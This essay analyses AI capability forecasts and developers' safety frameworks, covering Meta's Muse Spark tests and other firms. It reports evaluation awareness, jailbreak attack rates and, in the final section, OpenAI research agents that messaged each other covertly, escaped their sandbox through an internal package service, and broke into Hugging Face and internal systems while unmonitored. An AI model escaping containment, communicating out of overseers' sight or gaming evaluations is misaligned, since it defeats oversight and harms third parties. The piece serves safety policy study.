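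The choice of forecasts can change whether expectations look too low or too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026, only one of the five settled predictions had come true, and all four misses had expected too much, for example that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Loud predictions are usually bold, so this sample is skewed towards overestimates about as strongly as a list of surprises is skewed towards underestimates. The State of AI Report, an annual review, avoids this selection problem by grading every forecast it has made. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but these totals don't show whether the misses were too high or too low.

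A fairer check sets the questions and closing date in advance and scores every answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did this for a survey of 421 people.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
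| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Three of the seven forecasts were clearly too low, two were too high and two were almost exact, so the tendency to forecast too low was much weaker than Todd's examples suggest. But forecasters most underestimated results on the hacking benchmark, the one closest to a dangerous capability, which is a problem for a developer that doubts such capabilities will appear.

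Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for the end of 2026, even though he made his later. A long timeline is not by itself a good reason to dismiss someone's forecast for next year. Within the survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task only after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be luck.

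### Capabilities that arrive before their effects

Some sceptics accept that AI will keep improving and doubt only how fast it will change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to improve quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which were "normal" technologies even though they transformed society.

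The economy has so far behaved much as they would expect. Todd was wrong about mathematics but, like most forecasters, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

This argument doesn't justify light testing, though, because if it is right, capabilities will keep advancing, and capability thresholds are defined by those. It also applies less well to attackers than to hospitals or banks. A small group that wants help with a weapon doesn't have to wait for a regulator or retrain a workforce. Such a group does face other bottlenecks, as the trial with novices suggests, but a company that relies on them has to test whether they hold.

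Kapoor and colleagues give more direct support to doubts about automated AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models and better surrounding software, to get early warning if they are wrong. This seems the right model for a developer with similar doubts, because it tests those doubts under conditions that could disprove them.

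### One company's next model

Almost all of these forecasts concern the best result that any model achieves, while a capability-triggered commitment depends on what one company's model can do. If ten developers each have a 10% chance that their next model will reach some capability, and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model will reach it. An outsider who gives 65% for the field and a company leader who gives 10% for the company's own model can therefore both be right. A record of underestimating the field doesn't prove that the leader is underestimating that model.

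Company leaders also know things outsiders don't, such as how large the next training run will be and how an early version is doing. This may partly explain why they forecast more accurately than superforecasters in Todd's comparison. But the leaders whose forecasts attract attention are mostly enthusiasts, and a leader who expects little thinks more like the superforecasters, who did worst.

If a company's leader doubts that any language model will develop a dangerous capability, all the evidence of underestimation counts against that forecast, and a single result from another company can refute it. A leader who doubts only that the company's own models will have the capability next year is forecasting how far the company will trail the leading developers. If the field moves faster than expected and that distance stays the same, the company will also reach the capability sooner, by the same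 amount.

Forecasts about a single developer's triggers are rare. Epoch AI scored a few that concerned OpenAI's risk ratings for 2025. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. If the forecasts were sound and the ratings independent, all three would rise about 12% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of bias. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons.

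Such a forecast also has to predict the company's behaviour. Some forecasters thought OpenAI had a reason to under-report its risks. They gave a 40% chance that its rating for persuasion would rise to "high". Nobody could score that forecast, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April.

### How large a margin the record justifies

A leader who knows that people tend to underestimate AI can correct for it. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the AI results about three times the odds that the superforecasters did, and even the experts were too low. Tripling the odds turns a 1% credence into about 3%, above the 2.2% at which the thorough test in the earlier example became worthwhile, but it turns 0.1% into only 0.3%. A correction of this size should change the decision of a moderate doubter, but not of someone nearly certain that dangerous capabilities won't appear.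 However, four related results are weak evidence for an exact multiplier.

The consequences are larger for planning. Say that a leader expects a capability in *N* months and that the safeguards take *B* months to build. If the capability arrives *k* times sooner than expected, work on the safeguards has to begin by month

*N*/*k* − *B*.

For a leader who expects the capability in five years and needs one year to build the safeguards, this gives:

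| How many times sooner it arrives | Month of arrival | Latest month to start on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as expected) | 60 | 48 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | Immediately |

It is quite ordinary for AI to reach a capability in half the time forecast. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon, by METR's measure at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Counting from August 2025, when he joined the panel, that took eight months instead of 16. His forecasts for FrontierMath were further off. If his two forecasts are points on a curve along which the odds of a right answer grow at a steady rate, he expected a score of 94% in about 56 months. It took 13, so he was off by a factor of more than four. For the virology test, the factor was at least five.

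Those last two cases are famous because they were surprises, so they shouldn't set anyone's central estimate. In Epoch AI's fixed set of questions, the typical error was small. But a safety margin is meant for the bad cases, and a company that starts in month 48 will be late after any underestimate. Planning for a factor of two would cover the ordinary errors. Planning for a factor of four or five means starting almost immediately, which is a lot to ask of a company that doubts the capability is coming.

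Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A company can reduce this problem by running extra tests before it commits to extra safeguards. Another round of thorough testing costs comparatively little and creates no further obligations if it finds nothing dangerous. It may also reveal that the five-year estimate was wrong while there is still a year left to build safeguards.

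### Who experts think should set the thresholds

Under a voluntary framework, the leader who makes the forecast also chooses the margin. Most experts on AI policy dislike that arrangement, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

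| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Developers should check at regular intervals whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.41 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

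The experts were divided on whether capability thresholds should decide when development pauses, with average agreement of 0.50. Agreement was stronger, at 0.83, when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. They disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to risk. The survey records opinions, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

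Private-sector respondents differed from the others on questions relevant to self-assessment. They leaned slightly against using computation to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 vs. 1.33), and less worried that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to apply (0.67 vs. 1.46). The group was small, probably about 25 people, and Schuett and colleagues don't separate AI developers from other businesses.

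## The record of developers that doubted the danger or placed themselves behind the frontier

Finding out whether doubt weakens testing requires identifying the developers that doubt the danger, which is difficult. An executive's public statement that the technology will not become dangerous is direct evidence of what that executive expects. More often, outsiders infer that a company's leaders see no danger because the company tests little, but it may just as well be short of money, staff or time.

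Meta is the best-documented case. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly explained his doubts about the danger for years. The company wrote its first safety framework during that time, and later rewrote it and applied it to new models.

### Meta's sceptical chief scientist

In an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, LeCun said that large language models "are not a path towards human-level intelligence". He supported this by comparing a model's training data with what a child sees. A model trained on about 10 trillion tokens receives roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second the optic nerve has carried about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, some 50 times as much. LeCun thinks most human knowledge comes from this kind of experience and that people never write it down.

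This argument is about physical common sense, so it applies better to some dangerous capabilities than to others. It suggests that a model will be poor at guiding a novice through hands-on laboratory work, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues found in their trial. It offers little reassurance about hacking, where nearly everything the model has to read and write is text.

LeCun was more careful about weapons. He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as evidence that current systems did not make it easier to devise recipes for bioweapons, but he added that "future systems are a different story". He proposed countering the danger from those systems by releasing them as widely as possible, so that defenders stay ahead of attackers. No capability test could refute this position, because even if a model showed every dangerous capability in a safety framework, LeCun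 could still hold that AI built with good intentions would defeat AI built with bad ones.

Yann LeCun still dismissed the danger in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity and he called the idea "complete B.S." (TechSpot, *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*). By April 2026 he had left Meta and founded AMI Labs to pursue a different approach. Brown University (2026) quotes him that month using the same phrase about the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

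These opinions are an unreliable guide to Meta's conduct. In the same month as the TIME interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made artificial general intelligence one of the company's central goals. Under Meta's first framework, unnamed "senior-level decision-makers", rather than the chief scientist, had the final say on risk.

### What Meta promised in 2025

Under the framework Meta published in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), the company's expectations of a model affected how closely it would look for danger. The framework did not cover models that trailed the most advanced ones. Meta promised to work out in advance how attackers might use any model it expected to go significantly beyond the current frontier. It had no fixed set of tests and instead chose tests as a model's general abilities rose. For example, it would typically test for cyber risks once a model could code well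 enough.

Meta concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons because it did not want to spread its efforts across theoretical risks that might not plausibly come from "the technology we are actually building". This is sensible if Meta is right about which risks are plausible. But it allows Meta to choose which risks to look for based on an argument like LeCun's, before anyone runs a test.

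Even good tests would have had trouble triggering the top threshold. In its first round of tests, Meta looked for all the capabilities an attacker would need in a given scenario, and only if it found all of them would it ask whether the model could "uniquely enable" the attack. The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that a model that helped with only one important step would escape the threshold.

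The objection gets stronger when tests are imperfect. Suppose a scenario needs five capabilities, the model has them all, and each test independently detects its capability with probability 0.9. The chance of detecting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each probability is 0.7, the chance falls to about 17%. Meta's reasoning has some basis, because a plan with a missing step fails, but an attacker may get that step from somewhere else, or the model may have the capability and the test missed it.

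If a model reached the critical threshold, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and rate the model again. People who doubt that models cause real harm can usually name another barrier.

The framework was stricter one level down, where a model rated "high" had to stay with a core research team until mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta planned to keep publishing the weights of its models, which anyone can retrain, so this promise could have restricted its releases. At least one outside reader thought the promise was meaningfully stronger than anything they had expected from Meta.

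### Version 2

By April 2026 Meta had replaced this document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its version 2.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| A model is "high" if | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario | It could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
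| Instruction at "high" | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Instruction at "critical" | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| A harm counts as new if | Existing tools cannot bring it about | Existing tools without general-purpose AI cannot bring it about |
| Who assigns the rating | Senior decision-makers | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |

The instructions in version 2 sound much milder than those in the first version, but the underlying rules changed less. The first version also allowed Meta to release a "high" risk model once mitigations had reduced the risk, and to resume development once it had identified adequate mitigations. Version 2 requires Meta to have implemented and validated the safeguards. Meta arguably raised its standard of proof for safeguards, even though the headings alone suggest a retreat.

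The new baseline fixes a fault in the old wording, which made a harm look less new each time another company released a better model. Meta now compares the harm with what attackers could do without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release can't raise the baseline. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains only in part of the definition of "critical".

Meta still judges its own models. The Chief AI Officer helps assign the risk rating and also approves the release. A later version of a model needs a new report after a "substantial" increase in computing resources or a material gain in dangerous skills, and the company decides what counts as substantial. METR's four-fold rule or a fixed date would leave less room for argument.

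### What Meta found when it tested

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first big model under version 2, on 8 April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In an announcement about its new testing, Meta had promised to publish its results, its reasoning and the shortcomings of its evaluations. It ran the tests before the launch but dated the report 28 April, so outsiders had to wait 20 days to check the reasoning.

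Meta's Muse Spark met the trigger 27 months after LeCun's statement about bioweapons. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the model without safeguards was likely at the "high" level for chemical and biological risk, because Meta could not rule out a material contribution to an attack. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the average score of expert virologists. The result doesn't refute LeCun, who had made an exception for future systems, but any plan that relied on the 2024 evidence was out of date by then.

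Meta also tested three unnamed open models on the particular obstacles an attacker would face. The best of them did about as well as Muse Spark, scoring 53.3 on chemical threats against Muse Spark's 66.7, 56.3 on biological threats against 50.0, and the same 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Under the "uniquely enable" wording of 2025, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark did not uniquely enable anything because it was no better than a model anyone could download for free, but under version 2 its staff had to build safeguards.

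In April, Meta's staff saw a "substantial gap" between what Muse Spark could do in cybersecurity and what a serious attack would require, and rated the risk "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* kept the same ratings in June for a version that sets several agents to work on a problem. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, staff could no longer rule out a "high" risk.

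| Success rate on cyber tests | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0% | 0.5% | – | 26.0% |
| ExploitGym | – | 0.8% | – | 14.8% |
| Developer's cyber rating before safeguards | Moderate or lower | "High" not ruled out | No cyber threshold | High |

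So the substantial gap lasted ten weeks. How much the model had improved depends on the test. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the ratio of successes to failures rose almost sevenfold. On CyberGym the ratio nearly doubled, and on CyScenarioBench the model still failed almost every time. A leader who wanted to keep the old rating could have cited the CyScenarioBench result. Meta had another reason to change the rating, because the company was about to give outside developers access to the model, and they could attach their own tools.

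Meta does not look lax in this comparison. Its July model did far worse on the harder tests than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High. In April, Meta had already trained Muse Spark to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and had set up monitoring for misuse, although the model's rating did not strictly require this. Meta therefore had safeguards to build on when the rating changed, and a leader who thinks a capability is still some way off should prepare in the same way.

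The same reports show that a company's estimate of the distance between two existing models can change quickly, which matters for companies that justify light testing by their distance from the frontier. In April, Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 46.2 on a set of biological design tasks and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5, a gap of about 13 points. Ten weeks later, in July, it listed the same two models at 39.2 and 62.4, a gap of about 23 points. A rule that depends on being "well behind" therefore needs a generous margin.

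### Outside findings and remaining doubts

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. In a follow-up, Meta found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Meta also conceded that behavioural tests alone could not rule out a model capable of making a whole evaluation look credible, a limitation that applies to every developer.

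The safeguards depend on Meta's judgement as well. In April the deployed system refused 98% of requests on a test of dangerous biology, a higher rate than the rival models. But an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those requests covered all kinds of forbidden content, and the attacker faced the model without Meta's outer defences, so the figure does not measure how often the deployed system would give weapons advice. It does suggest that reasonable people could disagree with Meta's judgement of "moderate or lower".

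The departure of a famous sceptic is only one possible cause of the stricter testing. Meta's new AI leadership, under Alexandr Wang, does expect a lot from AI, and version 2 opens with the aim of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone. But the models also became more capable at about the same time, and by then rivals had begun to add safeguards against biological misuse and lawmakers had begun to require safety documents.

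Meta had also started to offer its leading model through its own assistant instead of publishing the weights. A company that controls access can admit that a model is dangerous and still release it with filters. If it published the weights, it couldn't rely on filters, and the same admission might prevent the release. Meta's conduct in 2026 may therefore have had as much to do with admitting danger being less likely to block a release as with anyone's beliefs.

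### Magic, a believer without the chips

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, had high expectations for AI and few chips, the opposite of LeCun's Meta. Its chief executive, Eric Steinberger, started it after concluding in 2022 that artificial general intelligence was closer than he had thought, according to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. Magic's safety policy still postponed full dangerous-capability tests until its models' coding scores passed a set level. The reasoning resembles that of METR's template for developers behind the frontier. An outsider who saw only that the tests were missing might have thought Magic doubted the danger.

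Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a large advance the company made in September 2026. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000. It then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and outperformed every publicly available open base model at predicting text. (A base model has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.) Magic says such a model usually costs more than $100 million. It expects to go on to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research.

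This would be a problem for almost any rule about when to test. If the efficiency held as the model grew, the scale-up took Magic in a single step to about ten times the effective compute of DeepSeek's model. That is more than the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first framework. Raw computation would have given little warning, because the larger run used only about five times as much as GPT-3 did in 2020.

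A trigger based on coding scores has a different weakness. A base model is already good at predicting text before anyone has trained it to do a programmer's job, so its coding score can stay low after the important advance has happened. Magic's trigger would probably fire once the company finished a product. It could fire sooner, but only if staff wanted to know what the model could do and did the extra training early to test it.

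Meta also recovered, though more slowly. Over nine months it rebuilt its methods until it could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation. A developer measured to be behind the frontier has good reason to test lightly at that point, but only weak reason to assume it will have a year's notice before its position changes.

### Developers that publish their weights

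The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released downloadable weights for Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies' leaders expect dangerous capabilities. A short safety report would not settle the question, since it could reflect doubt about the danger, haste, a small staff or different local rules.

These developers' models are easier to assess than their beliefs because others can test the models. In Meta's April tests of social engineering, the skill of manipulating people into giving up access or information, Meta's Muse Spark scored 57.3, only slightly ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 54.0. Qwen3 scored 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 scored 41.2.

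Publishing weights can also make the bargain that Karnofsky offered to doubters much more expensive, because it can greatly raise *s*, the cost of safeguards and delay in the earlier formula *t* + *ps*. If a leader puts *p*, the chance that the capability appears, at 1%, tests cost $1 million, and the safeguards are filters and monitoring that cost $20 million, then signing has an expected cost of $1.2 million, mostly for testing. But a developer that publishes weights can't keep filters attached to them, so the promised safeguard may be to withhold the model. If withholding it would cost $2 billion in lost business, the expected cost of signing is $21 million.

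These figures are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on them. Karnofsky expects that doubters would have to do little beyond running evaluations, but this holds only if the safeguards are affordable. A sincere sceptic whose whole strategy is open release has a good commercial reason to refuse the commitment, and nobody can recall its models once they are released.

### Google DeepMind and AI that speeds up research

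Google DeepMind takes many dangers seriously, but it doubts one capability, AI's ability to speed up its own development. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

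But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on 29 November.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year, all of it due to human researchers. As the easy improvements run out, the researchers contribute only 6 points a year, and AI contributes the other 4. Progress is no faster than in earlier years, but AI accounts for 40% of it, and the pace is about 1.7 times what the company would achieve today without AI.

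In October the company credited computation and organisation for its best recent result, but in November Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit for recent gains to AI. The two statements may have concerned different models, or he may have been speaking loosely. Even so, a company that watched only for a faster pace could miss a growing dependence on AI while something else was slowing down. It would see a sudden acceleration only when that slowdown ended.

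Google DeepMind's doubt is better than most because the company measured its own progress and reported the results, including a figure for human involvement that it can measure again next quarter. If the share of code changes that need a human fell from 88% to 40%, outsiders would know that the October finding was out of date.

### Did doubters test less than similar companies?

Developers' doubts about the danger are only loosely linked to weak safety documents. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta's 2025 framework above those of Magic, whose chief executive expected artificial general intelligence early, and xAI, whose founder Elon Musk has warned about dangerous AI for years. The three lowest scores went to Magic, Naver and Cohere, which all have far fewer resources than Google or Microsoft. Differences in money and staff would explain these low scores at least as well as differences in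 belief.

But a company can write a decent framework and still test its models poorly. AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, rated Meta far below Google DeepMind. That is consistent with the idea that a company with a prominent sceptic did less, but also with Meta being behind the frontier or having a different view of what open release requires.

A fair comparison would take companies with equally capable models and compare how many tests each one ran, how much effort it put into elicitation and how many results it published. Version 2 of Meta's framework could provide some of this information, because it commits the company to report the time and resources it spent on evaluations and to test comparable models alongside its own. In 2026 Meta used several of the same cyber tests as Anthropic and OpenAI, so its results can at least be compared with theirs, but by then Meta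 was no longer a clear example of a developer that doubted the danger.

Cohere, NVIDIA and Amazon also published frameworks that received low scores. A low score doesn't show whether executives expected no danger, thought their models were too weak to matter, or gave the work too few people and too little time. Calling these companies doubters on that evidence would assume the link between doubt and weak frameworks that is in question.

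### Who signed and who published

If doubters lose little by signing, most of them should be willing to sign. The Seoul commitments partly support this idea. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published a framework by December 2025. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu were among the eight that had not. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek did not sign.

The timing is less encouraging. METR had already counted twelve published policies in March 2025, so the number did not grow over the next nine months. The signatories had promised to publish by the AI summit in Paris that February, and Meta's framework appeared a week before it. The deadline seems to have prompted only companies that were already inclined to publish. If conditional promises were as small a burden for doubters as their designers hoped, a few of the other eight signatories might have been expected to follow once they had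 twelve competitors' policies to copy.

Signing at a summit is also weak evidence that a company was persuaded by a compromise. A company with no opinion about *p* may still sign because its government is hosting, because its rivals are signing, or because it wants a say in later rules.

Meta is the best example of successful recruitment, since it signed safety commitments and published a framework while LeCun was its chief scientist. But by the time its trigger was met in 2026, Meta had different leaders and a rewritten framework that defined danger more broadly. It is therefore unknown how Meta would have responded to the same results under the promise it made in 2025.

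### Whether recruiting doubters was a mistake

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the strategy failed. In a 2026 discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled that about three years earlier, people worried about AI could either try to convince policymakers that progress was already too fast, or accept that policymakers and company staff were unconvinced and ask them only for conditional promises. He estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into the conditional plan, though he later agreed that he had overstated how much of Anthropic's safety work depended on it.

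In his view, the plan got almost nothing in return. He argues that no company or country really signed up to an if-then commitment, and that the few that did something similar came to regret it. He sees no clear tests that could serve as triggers. He would have preferred policies that take effect at once, such as legal liability for harms, a tax on AI chips, or a halt to building data centres. These would not have had to wait for a company that doubts the danger to find dangerous capabilities in its own model.

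Karnofsky replied that political support for slowing AI down had fallen short of what he and others had hoped, and that this was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have sacrificed a good deal of useful safety research and prevented almost no catastrophic risk. He also thinks the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has had a significant effect on companies, and he sees elements of it in California's SB 53 and Europe's code of practice. Habryka answered that he had never proposed a sudden pause in 2023, only steady pressure on the pace of development.

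Much of the disagreement is about what the "then" in these if-then commitments was supposed to be. If it meant safeguards, Meta is a counterexample to Habryka's claim, because it rated two models as potentially dangerous, built protections and published its reasons. But Meta released both models, which is consistent with his claim if the "then" meant slowing down. In 2024 Karnofsky expected that a developer would probably have to pause at such a point, but companies have since decided that filters and monitoring are good enough to go ahead.

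Habryka's complaint about the doubters is harder to answer. Sceptics can sign a conditional promise without being persuaded, so it gives nobody much reason to change their mind. He reports that almost every policymaker he has seen think seriously about the subject concludes that preventing superintelligence is paramount. Those policymakers were probably the most open to the idea to begin with, so his experience may not apply to executives with a model to sell. But if even some company leaders had been persuaded in 2023, they would have gone into the 2026 tests with a higher *p* and their own reason to pay for good ones.

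## The record of developers that expected danger

Anthropic and OpenAI have warned for years that their own models could become dangerous, so doubt about the danger should not be what weakens their commitments. If their triggers also fail, part of the cause must be something else, such as cost, competition or ordinary mistakes. The comparison with developers that doubt the danger is rough, because both companies are richer and better staffed than most. The public record also makes their triggers look more reliable than they are, because a company announces when a trigger fires but has nothing to announce when it wrongly places a model below a threshold.

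### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for models that could help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, but Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this. Karnofsky uses this case as his example of the grey zone in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic applied the rule-out standard, whereas a developer that doubted the danger could have seen the same results and waited for proof.

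It was harder to say what the safeguards had to achieve, so honest readers could have disagreed about whether Anthropic had kept its promise. To resist jailbreaks, Anthropic used filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which its researchers prioritised largely because of the policy. To protect the weights, it concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But staff disagreed about the security standard. Some thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably meets even without the new limits.

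The activation also affected later decisions. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. When staff later considered changing a filter or exempting a customer from it, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report.

OpenAI similarly warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology, then released ChatGPT Agent in July and rated it High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

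By December 2025, OpenAI was also planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason was that the models could work for extended periods. A leader who thought the chance of danger was near zero would be unlikely to plan this way.

In all these cases, the company could keep its commitment by adding filters and monitoring, and still release the model. The cases are good evidence that worried leaders will accept safeguards before anyone has proved a danger, but weak evidence about what they would do if the commitment required them to stop.

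### How agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI faced a more demanding commitment in the summer of 2026. Its framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The break-in began during a dangerous-capability evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents attack flawed software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, as is good practice. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. They used it to leave one another messages, then exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They found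 login credentials that were already public, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time |
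| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents in a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took Artifactory offline, but resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–21 July | An alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the evaluation, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |
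| 7 August | Tests showed a large advance in Astra's hacking ability | Said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and paused some Astra work |
| 18 August | | Announced a two-week training pause, new monitoring and a revision of its framework |
| 28 August | | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Further tests confirmed Astra's ability | Declared the Critical threshold met and the safeguards sufficient for release |

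Most of the activity in the break-in came from an internal research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls IM1. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship, which ran without its usual safeguards. Sol's agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, gives Sol a cybersecurity rating of High, one level below Critical. On the same day, an IM1 agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, the isolated test environment.

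In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described IM1 as even more capable than Sol but gave no rating for it. OpenAI can't have rated it Critical, because the company later called Astra the first model it had designated at that level. IM1, which did most of the damage, was therefore rated no higher than a model OpenAI was selling to the public, and it may not have been rated at all.

OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. But it discloses that a different internal model from Astra's family regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left, and then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. That model had different post-training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, so its conduct is only indirect evidence about Astra.

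### Why nobody stopped the agents

OpenAI already had tools that could have caught this. It monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. In retrospective tests, its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had left the model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do.

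This explanation complicates the comparison with developers that doubt the danger, because low expectations can do the same damage at a company that worries about it. OpenAI's leaders expected dangerous capabilities in general and had planned for High cyber ratings since December, but they underestimated one research model, and that was enough to weaken the checks on it. A worried company should still make this mistake less often than a doubting one.

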